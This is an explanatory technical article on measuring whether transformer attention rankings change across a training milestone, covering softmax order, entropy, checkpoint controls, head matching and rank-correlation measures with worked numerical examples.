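# Comparing attention rankings before and after a training milestone

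## What is compared: attention weights at two points in training

Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns an attention weight to every token it can access, and this number controls how much information flows from that token to the position. Comparing attention rankings means sorting the tokens of a text by these weights, from most to least attended, in two versions of the same model and measuring how closely the two orders agree. This shows whether the model still attends most to the same tokens after further training.

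In the sentence "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", part of the network might give "trophy" the largest weight at the word "it" and "suitcase" the next largest. If the developers then train the model for another week on legal contracts, "trophy" may still rank above "suitcase", the two may change places, or the order may hold while the gap between them widens. Most of the technical work is distinguishing these outcomes.

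### Checkpoints and milestones

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one point in training, and a training milestone is an event that separates two checkpoints. Developers schedule many milestones themselves. One is the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Another is continued pretraining on new material, such as the very long texts used in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026). A third is fine-tuning for a task. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares a model before and after LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) looks across post-training,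 the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Other milestones are unplanned. For example, a head that copies earlier tokens can emerge abruptly in the middle of training, which *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) treats mathematically as a phase transition.

A milestone can be studied only if someone saved a checkpoint on each side of it, which limits the milestones that can be studied in public models. *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry* (2026) could follow GPT-2 small through nearly all of its training, but OLMo-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters, had too few dated checkpoints to fit a trend, so the paper analyzed only that model's final checkpoint.

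### From queries and keys to attention weights

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel, each with its own attention weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used eight heads per layer in its base model. A head multiplies each token's current representation by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, compares this to a memory searched by content, in which the query is the request, the keys are the addresses, and the values are the contents stored at those addresses.

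Now fix one query position, the position in the text whose query the head matches against the keys. The weight that this position gives to token j is

aⱼ = softmax(q·k/√d)ⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here q is the query vector of the chosen position and kⱼ is the key vector of token j. Each vector has d components. The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies matching components and adds the results, so it is large when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with d. If the components are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so with the 64 components that Vaswani and colleagues used, its typical size would be 8. They suspected that scores this large push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning. The scaled score zⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d is called a logit. Softmax raises e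 to the power of each logit and divides by the total, giving positive shares aⱼ that sum to 1. The head's output at that position is Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, the sum of the value vectors vⱼ, each multiplied by its share.

In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. A mask enforces this by setting the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each query position therefore has its own ranking over a different set of tokens. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so a text of 1,000 tokens yields 144,000 attention rankings, one for each combination of head and query position. To get a single ranking for the text, researchers must choose which of these to use or how to combine them.

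### Softmax keeps the order

For two visible tokens i and j under the same query, the denominator of the softmax cancels, and

aᵢ/aⱼ = exp(zᵢ − zⱼ)

The ratio exceeds 1 exactly when zᵢ exceeds zⱼ, so sorting tokens by weight or by logit gives the same ranking, with rank 1 for the most attended token.

Logits are safer to sort than weights, because rounding can create ties among very small weights. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to Gemma 7B, an open Google model, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest logit in its heads. The gap averaged 5.82 but reached 32.74. A token whose logit is 32.74 below the highest has a weight of at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. The common 16-bit format float16 rounds that weight to zero, along with the weights of other tokens whose logits differ.

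The same algebra covers temperature, a positive number τ that divides all the logits of a query before the softmax. The ratio of two weights becomes exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/τ). A τ below 1 stretches the differences between weights and a τ above 1 shrinks them, but no choice of τ changes the tokens' ranking. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use this property in *HARD-KV*, which compresses a model's memory of earlier tokens by keeping only the most relevant ones. They tune a temperature for each head on the condition that the set of k top-scoring tokens stays the same. *HLA* (2026) studies a variant of attention that needs less compute and multiplies F scores together. When the F scores use the same keys, raising F has exactly the same effect as lowering a softmax temperature to 1/F. The logarithm of every ratio between two weights grows F-fold, and the ranking of the keys does not change.

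The guarantee holds within one head and one query, but it can fail for an average over heads. In an example with three heads and two tokens, A and B, A's logit is 2.5 above B's in one head and 1 below B's in each of the other two. A's average weight is then 0.487, so B ranks first. If the temperature doubles in all three heads, A's average weight rises to 0.511 and A ranks first, even though the order within each head stays the same.

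A change that preserves attention rankings in the first layer may not preserve them in deeper layers. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) raises the temperature in every head of every layer to build a flattened copy of a model that recalls facts less well. All the rankings in the first layer stay the same, but its outputs change. The second layer computes its queries and keys from these changed outputs, so the order of the logits may change from that layer on.

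### Reordering and sharpening

Attention weights can change in two ways between checkpoints. Reordering changes how tokens rank by attention weight. Sharpening concentrates attention on fewer tokens, and it can happen without changing the ranking.

The usual measure of concentration is entropy,

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ ln aⱼ

which is 0 when one token takes all the attention and reaches its maximum, ln n, when n tokens share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Veličković and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature always lowers the entropy, except in the trivial case where all logits are equal and temperature has no effect. Entropy describes one list of weights at a time. The distance between two lists, P from the earlier checkpoint and Q from the later, calls for another measure, and a common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the average divergence of the two lists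 from their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σⱼ pⱼ ln(pⱼ/mⱼ) + ½ Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ/mⱼ)

It is 0 for identical lists and at most ln 2, about 0.69 nats, for lists that share no token with positive weight.

In a simplified version of the trophy and suitcase example, the position "it" can attend to only three tokens, "trophy", "suitcase" and "because", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The table compares this starting point with two possible later checkpoints. In one, further training has doubled all three logits, which is equivalent to halving the temperature. In the other, "trophy" and "suitcase" have swapped logits.

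| | trophy | suitcase | because | Entropy (nats) | JSD from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the milestone | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0 |
| After, logits doubled | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| After, logits swapped | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

Doubling the logits cuts the entropy almost in half without changing the order. The swap changes the top-ranked word but not the entropy, so a study that tracked only entropy would miss it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence registers both changes but does not distinguish between them. A larger divergence also does not always mean more reordering. If two tokens start at 0.40 and 0.39 and trade places, the top of the ranking changes while the divergence stays below 0.0001 nats, a shift too small to matter for most purposes. Rank measures and magnitude measures can each be misleading when reported alone, so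 a comparison of checkpoints should give both.

Real training seldom produces either change alone, and it is likely to change the head's inputs as well. Veličković and colleagues show that the sizes of a head's query and key matrices, and the lengths of the vectors that enter them, limit the gap between its highest and lowest logits. If the inputs stay the same, multiplying the query matrix by a constant greater than one lowers the temperature for every query in the head. Changing the directions of the queries raises some tokens' logits relative to others.

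Entropy also depends on the length of the text. Veličković and colleagues show that if the logits stay within a fixed range, each token's weight must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n as the number of visible tokens n grows. In Gemma 2B, the gap between the highest and lowest logits averaged 5.69 on the same code file. In a head with that gap and 4,000 visible tokens, no token can have a weight above about 0.07. A fall in entropy between two checkpoints is therefore informative only if both processed the same text, or at least texts of the same length.

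Published comparisons of checkpoints often report only magnitudes. The LoRA study, for instance, maps how much attention each head gives to certain features, such as matching words in a query and a document, and how fine-tuning changes that amount. An increase could mean that the tokens changed rank, that attention became more concentrated on tokens that already ranked high, or both.

### Stable rankings and stable importance

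To test whether an attention ranking is stable, one runs the same text through both checkpoints, sorts the tokens by attention weight and compares the lists. This doesn't directly test whether token importance is stable, because a token's importance is how much it affects the model's output. Attention weight is a disputed proxy for importance.

The token with the highest attention weight may not contribute most to a head's output. Token j contributes aⱼvⱼ, its weight times its value vector, and training can change the value vector without changing the weight. In the example above, suppose the value vectors of "trophy" and "suitcase" both have length 1 before the milestone, so their contributions have lengths 0.665 and 0.245. If further training shrinks the value vector of "trophy" to a quarter of its length and changes nothing else, "trophy" still ranks first by attention, but its contribution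 falls to 0.166, below that of "suitcase". Many other heads and layers then process the result and can amplify or cancel the difference.

Outputs can also depend on the size of the weights, which a ranking discards. When Zare Zade and colleagues raised the attention temperature, the model's predictions became worse for all kinds of tokens, but much more for those that carry facts than for grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The experiment shows that preserving every ranking in the first layer does not guarantee similar output, but it does not isolate the effect of flatter weights, because the rankings in later layers may also have changed.

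Testing whether a token is important therefore requires changing what the model can read from it and seeing how the output changes. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) runs such tests and also tracks the attention weight from the final position to one designated "condition token", through pretraining and into fine-tuning, in models pretrained on either a balanced or an imbalanced curriculum. Under the imbalanced curriculum, attention to this token in layer 1 emerged earlier and remained high. Cutting the attention link from the final position to the token in that layer made misaligned output more probable, and this effect appeared earlier and was larger in models trained on the imbalanced curriculum. Another test replaced the layer's attention output at the final position with the output from a different, rule-triggering text, which shifted the model's prediction towards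 the answer that fitted the other text.

The attention curves alone show only where the final position attended. Cutting the link showed that the output depends on the condition token, and the replacement test showed that the information in that layer is enough to steer the prediction. These results concern the weight of a single token, but claims about a full ranking also require interventions. To argue that token importance persisted through a milestone, a researcher needs to intervene on the same tokens in the same texts at both checkpoints and find effects of similar size.

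## Building two rankings that can be compared

Comparing two attention rankings is meaningful only if both order the same tokens, from the same query position in the same text. With different inputs, the rankings can differ even if training changed nothing. Tokui and colleagues studied models before and after continued pretraining on long texts. They describe a procedure that keeps the inputs fixed, and most of its steps also apply to other milestones.

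### The same text in the same template

The first step is to choose a set of texts. Tokui and colleagues used 300 examples of about 32,000 tokens and 300 of about 64,000. The examples came from RULER, a benchmark in which a model must find short pieces of information, called needles, in a long context.

Both checkpoints must also split the text into the same tokens. If developers change the tokenizer at the milestone, "suitcase" may be one token before and two after, and the two lists will no longer match. Summing the weights over the pieces of each word restores a common unit, but the lists then rank words rather than tokens.

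Prompt templates can distort a comparison even when the tokenizer stays the same. Assistant models read prompts in a chat template, which adds markers for each speaker's role, while base models learn mostly from plain text. *Many Biases, One Circuit* tested models on multiple-choice questions that included a hint towards a wrong option, such as "I think the answer is B". For three heads of the base model Llama-3.1-8B, it counted how often the letter of the hinted option received the largest attention weight from the last prompt token. With identical parameters, the average across the heads was 40% of questions in plain text and 0% in chat format.

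After supervised fine-tuning, the figure in chat format was 49%. Comparing the two models in chat format suggests that fine-tuning created this attention, but comparing the base model in plain text with the tuned model in chat format suggests that little changed. Both readings are risky because the base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly in chat format, even without a cue.

A better design runs both checkpoints in both formats. When the study measured behaviour this way, the direction of the change depended on the format. The comparison used only questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly without the cue, both before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, the share of answers that switched to the cued option rose from 0% to 48% in chat format but fell from 75% to 58% in plain text.

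Small differences between chat templates are easy to overlook. For OLMo-2-32B, the template at one post-training stage adds a beginning-of-text token, and the template at the next stage does not. The extra token shifts every later token by one position and changes which token comes first. The first token is often an attention sink, which means it receives a lot of attention regardless of its content. Printing the final token lists before the experiment catches such errors.

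Settings used only at inference must match too. In some tests, Tokui and colleagues multiplied the pretrained model's logits by a factor that grows with position and reaches about 1.27 after 32,768 tokens. Like any temperature change, this scaling can reorder tokens in deeper layers. They switched it off when they compared rankings.

### The same answer and the same query positions

If each checkpoint generates its own answer, the contexts diverge at the first token where the answers differ. Teacher forcing prevents this. The researcher appends a fixed reference answer to the prompt and feeds the same full sequence to both checkpoints.

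Tokui and colleagues chose six retrieval tasks whose reference answers have only one possible token order. They took the attention weights of the queries that predict the first three answer tokens, expecting retrieval to be hardest at the start, when little of the answer is available to guide the rest. The first of these queries is at the last token of the prompt, because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it.

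The drawback is that the earlier checkpoint might never have produced the reference answer. Before continued pretraining, these models scored between 16 and 27 out of 100 on the full benchmark, so in many examples the second and third queries follow the beginning of a correct answer that the earlier model would probably not have given. The query at the last prompt token avoids this problem because no answer text precedes it, and *Many Biases, One Circuit* measures attention only there. However, a ranking from that position shows only where the model attends as it begins to answer, not how it processed the rest of the prompt.

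### Visible tokens and ties

A ranking should include only the tokens that the mask leaves visible. Masked tokens have zero weight at both checkpoints, so including them would inflate the agreement between the rankings. In the models of Tokui and colleagues, three of every four layers let each position attend only to the latest 512 tokens. At position 32,000 in such a layer, about 31,500 masked tokens would tie for last place in both rankings. The study ranked tokens only in the other layers, which attend to the whole context.

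The two lists of ranks must then line up by token position, so that the third entry in each is the rank of the third token. Matching by word would fail because words repeat. In the cue experiments, the cued letter appears in both the cue and the option labels, and in 92% to 95% of questions it appears again in the answer instruction. Ranking by position keeps these occurrences separate, which a single count of attention to "B" would not do.

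Logits are safer to sort than weights, but they can still tie at low precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in language models, has only 128 distinct values between one power of two and the next. If all of a head's logits lie between 2 and 8, they can take about 256 values. With 4,000 visible tokens, an average of about 16 would share each value. Computing and storing the logits in 32-bit precision removes most of these ties.

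Tokui and colleagues used average ranks for the remaining ties, so three tokens that share places 4 to 6 all receive rank 5. Many sorting functions instead leave tied tokens in their original order, which is the same at both checkpoints. With such a function, 1,000 tokens whose weights round to zero at both checkpoints would seem to keep their exact order through the milestone, but only because of how the function handles ties.

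Using the same checkpoint as both the "before" and the "after" model tests the whole procedure, since the two rankings should then be identical. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports a related check, in which replacing a checkpoint's attention weights with a recorded copy of the same weights reproduced its output logits to four decimal places.

### Which heads to compare

A head index such as "layer 13, head 7" identifies a location in the model. If the later checkpoint started from the parameters of the earlier one, and nobody rearranged the heads in between, the index refers to the same parameters further along in training. Tokui and colleagues therefore matched heads by layer and index within each training run. In their models, several query heads share one set of keys, but each has its own attention weights, so the index must be that of the query head.

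Heads can also keep their function through fine-tuning. *Many Biases, One Circuit* identified eight heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that carry much of the effect of cues. The researchers also fine-tuned the base model three times, each time on a different sample of 200 general assistant examples. In these new models, resetting the outputs of the same eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 54% to 73% of the answers that the cue had switched. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 3%. Most retrieval heads, which copy information from the context, also kept their indices through continued pretraining in the models of Tokui and colleagues.

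Over a longer stretch of pretraining, a function can move to another head. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1b, an open model with 16 layers of 8 heads, and ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the last word in order to predict "are". The researchers measured the agreement gap G, the average log-probability of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They then scored each head by intervening on its output at the last word:

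necessity = (G − G_average) / G

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_other)

G_average is the gap after replacing the head's output with its average over many sentences. G_swap is the gap after inserting the head's output from the matching sentence with "key". G_other is the gap, still measured as "are" minus "is", when the model reads the whole "key" sentence. A score near 1 on both measures means the head carries nearly all of the information about grammatical number.

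Pythia-1b learned agreement early and mostly retained it, with 99.0% accuracy at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training, step 143,000. At first, heads 7 and 2 in layer 15 carried almost all of the information. By step 18,000, head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so until the end, with head 2 in layer 15 as a weaker second channel. None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. The study measured the causal effect of heads and did not rank tokens by attention.

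Matching heads by index and matching them by function can answer different questions. Comparing layer 15, head 7 with itself across checkpoints shows how that head's attention changed. Comparing its earlier ranking with that of layer 13, head 7 at the end of training shows whether the new agreement head ranks tokens as the old one did. Low similarity in the first comparison may only reflect that the head no longer has its earlier function.

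Separately trained models have no natural pairing of heads. Swapping two heads in a layer, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, doesn't change what the model computes, so the index at which a function ends up depends on the random start. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads by their attention weights rather than by index. They trained each of 26 model designs repeatedly from different random seeds, 50 times for models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 times for models with 12.

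One study compared each attention head in a model with every head in the same layer of another model, using the cosine similarity of their attention weights. It averaged the similarity over a set of prompts and kept the best match. A head's stability is its average best-match score across all the other training runs. In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability averaged about 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. It also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, a reason for caution with the much longer texts that ranking studies use.

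Even a high score doesn't guarantee similar rankings, because the largest weights dominate cosine similarity. The weights (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) and (0.90, 0.04, 0.06) have a similarity of 0.9995, although the second and third tokens swap ranks. Taking the best of eight candidates also raises the score, even when no real counterpart exists. Poor matches probably do the most damage in the middle layers, where Bali and colleagues found that heads differ most from others in the same layer.

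### Keeping one head or choosing again

The rule for selecting a head can decide the result, even when the checkpoints come from the same training lineage. At each of 15 checkpoints of five models, *Many Biases, One Circuit* chose the head in a fixed range of layers that attended most to the cue, then measured how often the cued letter was that head's most attended token. The correlation between this rate and the share of answers that followed the cue was r = 0.96. When the head was instead chosen once, on the base model, and kept for later checkpoints, the correlation over 10 checkpoints was r = −0.47.

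Choosing the head again after training tests whether the model has some head that attends strongly to the cue when the model follows it. Keeping the head chosen on the base model tests whether that head's attention changes along with behaviour. A model could rely more on cues after training even though that head attends to them less.

The correlations of 0.96 and −0.47 cover different numbers of checkpoints, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of head selection. With 10 independent points, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so −0.47 is weak evidence of a negative relationship. The 0.96 comes mostly from the contrast between base and post-trained models. Among the ten post-trained checkpoints alone, the correlation was 0.58 (p = 0.08).

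The measure is also partly circular, because heads tend to attend to the letter that the model is about to choose. In questions without a cue, the selected heads of Tulu and OLMo models attended most to the letter of a given wrong option in 22% to 47% of cases when the model chose that option, and in 4% when it answered correctly.

For a study of reordering, using the same head before and after the milestone is the better default, because choosing again after the milestone mixes changes within a head with differences between heads. Researchers who want both results can select heads on one set of texts and compare rankings on another, so that chance variation in the selection texts does not inflate the result for the reselected heads.

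### One row, one column or an average

The simplest unit to rank is the row of attention weights from one head at one query position. For their 16-head models, Tokui and colleagues compared 86,400 pairs of rankings at each text length, drawn from six layers, three queries and 300 examples. They computed the agreement within each pair before averaging the results.

Averaging the weights first can change the order even when no head reorders its tokens, as the earlier temperature example showed. The same can happen when one head becomes flatter and another sharper:

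| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Head 1, after | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Head 2, before | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Head 2, after | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Average, before | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1, 3, 2 |
| Average, after | 0.275 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 3, 1, 2 |

The order of the averages changes because head 2 is now the sharper of the two heads and so has more influence at the top of the ranking. Reporting only this ranking would make a change in sharpness look like reordering.

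Averaging weights across heads can also hide changes in their rankings. Suppose one head has weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), another has (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), and the two exchange their weights at the milestone. Both heads reorder their top two tokens, but the average remains (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Averaging ranks instead of weights removes the influence of sharpness but can discard too much information. In the table, every token would have an average rank of 2 at both checkpoints. Comparing rankings within each head and then averaging the agreement avoids these errors, although the final average can still hide large changes in a few heads.

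Some analyses rank tokens by the total attention they receive, summed over all query positions. In models that generate text, this total favours early tokens because more positions can attend to them. If a head spreads its attention evenly over all visible tokens in a 1,000-token text, the first token receives a total of about 7.5, the 500th about 0.69 and the last 0.001. A head that did this at two checkpoints would produce the same ranking both times, even though it didn't distinguish between tokens at either one.

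Dividing each total by the number of queries that can attend to the token reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Under even attention, the first token would still average 0.0075 and the last 0.001, because early queries divide their attention among fewer tokens. One remedy is to multiply each weight by the number of tokens its query can attend to before averaging, which gives every token a value of 1 under even attention. Another is to rank only prompt tokens, using only queries in the answer, all of which can attend to the whole prompt.

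### Attention sinks and special tokens

An attention sink often ranks first at both checkpoints, and this agreement can hide changes among the other tokens. Suppose a sink stays first in a list of four tokens while the other three reverse their order. Three of the six token pairs keep their order, but all three include the sink, so removing it leaves only reversed pairs.

A sink's effect on measured agreement depends on the length of the list and how many of the top tokens are compared. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single sink is in only 0.2% of all token pairs. If the comparison covers only the five most attended tokens, the sink guarantees at least one match. If it covers only the top token, the sink can produce perfect agreement by itself. Punctuation, line breaks and the role markers of a chat template can have similar effects when they draw much attention.

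Tokui and colleagues ranked every visible token, including sinks. This describes all of the head's attention and is the natural choice when a sink may have formed or faded between the checkpoints, as can happen during pretraining. Excluding sinks shows more clearly how the head ranks the content of the text. The excluded positions must be the same at both checkpoints, for example the first token and all template markers. Dropping whichever token ranks first could remove different tokens before and after the milestone, and so hide the change being studied.

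Within one row, removing a token doesn't change the order of the others, whether or not the researcher rescales their weights to sum to 1. In an average over heads, rescaling each head's weights first can change the order. Suppose one head gives 0.90 to the sink, 0.08 to token A and 0.02 to token B, while another gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Without rescaling, the averages are 0.19 for A and 0.26 for B. With rescaling, they are about 0.59 for A and 0.41 for B, so the order reverses. Rescaling makes both heads count equally in the ranking of the remaining tokens, even though those tokens receive only a tenth of the first head's attention.

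It is safer to run both checkpoints on the full text, exclude tokens only when ranking, and report the agreement between the rankings with and without those tokens. Deleting the first token from the text would change the inputs to every layer, and the next token might become the new sink.

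## Rank correlation over all tokens

A rank correlation coefficient summarizes in one number how well two lists of ranks, matched by token position, agree. The two standard coefficients are Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ. Both range from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical order, and average 0 for unrelated orders. They include every visible token, so in a long text they depend mostly on tokens that receive almost no attention.

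### Kendall's τ

Kendall's τ, which has nothing to do with the temperature τ, compares tokens two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same token ranks higher at both checkpoints, and discordant if the two tokens change places. With n tokens there are N = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If C of them are concordant and D discordant,

τ = (C − D) / N

Without ties, every pair is one or the other, so C = N − D and τ = 1 − 2D/N. The share of flipped pairs is therefore

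D/N = (1 − τ)/2

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) gives the same conversion for rankings of models by test score. A τ of 0.8 means that 10% of pairs flipped, and a τ of 0 means that half did. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) treated two evaluation metrics as potentially redundant only when τ exceeded 0.9, which means that fewer than 5% of pairs flipped.

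A text of 32,000 tokens has about 512 million pairs of tokens. Algorithms based on sorting count the discordant pairs without checking each pair, in time that grows only slightly faster than the number of tokens.

### Spearman's ρ

Spearman's ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of ranks, that is, their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Without ties it simplifies to

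ρ = 1 − 6 Σⱼ dⱼ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dⱼ is the difference between token j's ranks at the two checkpoints. The sum of squares also equals twice the total distance between the members of all discordant pairs, measured in places at the earlier checkpoint. A flip between tokens 100 places apart therefore lowers ρ 100 times as much as a flip between neighbours, while τ falls by the same amount for both.

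The inequalities in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) imply that two rankings of a long list with τ = 0.8 can have any ρ from about 0.70 to 0.98, so a report of "rank correlation 0.8" needs to name the coefficient. Both coefficients depend only on order, so if attention sharpens without reordering the tokens, both stay at 1.

### Eight tokens, two changes

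Suppose a head gives eight tokens the weights in the "Before" column. In case B, the milestone reverses the order of the five least attended tokens. In case C, it reverses the order of the three most attended. Ranks are in brackets.

| Token | Before | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 (1) | 0.40 (1) | 0.15 (3) |
| 2 | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) | 0.25 (2) |
| 3 | 0.15 (3) | 0.15 (3) | 0.40 (1) |
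| 4 | 0.08 (4) | 0.01 (8) | 0.08 (4) |
| 5 | 0.05 (5) | 0.02 (7) | 0.05 (5) |
| 6 | 0.04 (6) | 0.04 (6) | 0.04 (6) |
| 7 | 0.02 (7) | 0.05 (5) | 0.02 (7) |
| 8 | 0.01 (8) | 0.08 (4) | 0.01 (8) |

Eight tokens form 28 pairs. Reversing the order of five tokens flips the 10 pairs among them, and reversing the order of three flips 3 pairs. Half the sum of the absolute changes in attention weight is the share of attention that moved between tokens.

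| | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | (18 − 10)/28 = 0.286 | (25 − 3)/28 = 0.786 |
| Sum of squared rank differences | 16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16 = 40 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1 − 6 × 40/504 = 0.524 | 1 − 6 × 8/504 = 0.905 |
| Share of attention moved | (0.07 + 0.03 + 0 + 0.03 + 0.07)/2 = 0.10 | (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/2 = 0.25 |

Case C moves two and a half times as much attention as case B and replaces the top token, yet its τ and ρ are both much higher. A reader who saw only τ or ρ would conclude that case C was more stable.

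Neither coefficient depends on where in the list a flip occurs. Swapping tokens 1 and 2 gives τ = 0.929 and ρ = 0.976, and so does swapping tokens 7 and 8, although the first swap moves 15% of the attention and the second moves 1%.

### Ties

The formula for τ needs a correction when tokens tie. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) counts a tied pair as neither concordant nor discordant but keeps it in the denominator, so a ranking with ties scores below 1 when compared with itself. If low precision gave tokens 6, 7 and 8 the same weight, three of the 28 pairs would tie, and the self-comparison would score 25/28 = 0.893.

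The usual correction is τ-b,

τ-b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

where T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of tied pairs at the earlier and later checkpoints. In the self-comparison, τ-b is 25/25 = 1. In case C, with tokens 6, 7 and 8 tied at both checkpoints, it is (22 − 3)/25 = 0.76.

With ties, (1 − τ-b)/2 no longer reliably gives the share of flipped pairs. Suppose the three tokens have distinct weights before the milestone and tie afterwards, while the rest of the order stays the same. Then τ-b is 25/√(28 × 25) = 0.945, and the formula gives 2.8% of pairs flipped, although none did. To find the share of flips, researchers should count discordant pairs directly. For ρ, they should compute the Pearson correlation of the average ranks, because the shortcut with squared differences is exact only without ties.

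### Why the tail dominates

In a text of 1,000 tokens, 98% of the 499,500 pairs contain none of the ten most attended tokens. Reversing the order of those ten would flip only 45 pairs and give a Kendall's τ of 0.9998. Keeping them in place and shuffling the other 990 at random would give an average τ of 0.02.

Attention is usually much more concentrated on a few tokens than token pairs are. Suppose the logits in a very long text follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The top tenth of the tokens then receives about 76% of the attention, but 81% of all pairs lie entirely within the other nine tenths. In the long texts of Tokui and colleagues, the 10,000 most attended tokens received most of the attention on average. Pairs entirely within the remaining tokens make up 47% of all pairs at 32,000 tokens and 71% at 64,000.

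Many tokens in the tail also have nearly equal logits, so small changes can reorder them. Suppose further training adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every logit. Two tokens whose logits differ by 0.05 would swap places 36% of the time, while two whose logits differ by 0.5 would swap about 0.02% of the time. A low τ can therefore come from thousands of tiny changes that barely alter what the head attends to.

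Researchers who compare different importance scores for the same model have also met this problem. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, conceded that irrelevant words may add noise to τ. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrated the problem with invented scores for the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Two methods score "great" at 1.00 and 0.80, but order the other six words in opposite ways, with scores between 0.01 and 0.06. Fifteen of the 21 pairs are discordant, so τ is −0.43 even though both methods identify "great" as the important word.

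### Correlating the weights instead

Jukić and colleagues recommended the Pearson correlation of the raw scores rather than their ranks. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) also used it to compare attention weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. In the Rashomon example, the Pearson correlation is 0.99. For the eight tokens, it is 0.96 in case B and 0.52 in case C, where more attention moved.

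After this switch, though, a comparison of checkpoints no longer separates reordering from sharpening. If the logits of all eight tokens doubled at the milestone, no pair would change order, but the Pearson correlation of the weights would be 0.97, almost the same as in case B. As with cosine similarity, a few large weights can also determine most of the result.

*Ties Matter* (2023), which studies how to evaluate automatic scores for machine translation, recommends reporting both Pearson correlation and Kendall's τ when linear agreement and correct order both matter. This also suits attention, where a high Pearson correlation with a low τ suggests reordering in the tail.

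*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) averaged the ranks of image regions over many inputs, then compared the averages using Pearson rather than Spearman correlation. Spearman ranks the averages again, which makes all gaps between neighbours equal, even between regions that nearly tied. Spearman gave similar trends, but Pearson was slightly more stable.

### From logit correlation to flipped pairs

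A simple model shows how much reordering to expect from a given change in the logits. It assumes that the tokens are independent draws and that each token's logits before and after the milestone are jointly normal with Pearson correlation r. For any two tokens, the difference between their logits before the milestone and the difference after it are then also jointly normal with correlation r. The two tokens swap order when these differences have opposite signs.

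Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the probability that two such variables both fall below their medians as 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). By symmetry, both lie above them equally often, so a pair keeps its order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. Subtracting the probability of a flip gives

τ = (2/π) arcsin r

The corresponding result for Spearman's coefficient is

ρ = (6/π) arcsin(r/2)

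According to Xu and colleagues, the first formula gives the expected τ for a list of any length, while the second holds in the limit of long lists. At r = 0.9, the expected ρ is 0.89 for a long text but 0.83 for eight tokens.

| Correlation of logits, r | τ | ρ (long list) | Pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.483 | 33.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.713 | 0.891 | 14.4% |
| 0.95 | 0.798 | 0.945 | 10.1% |
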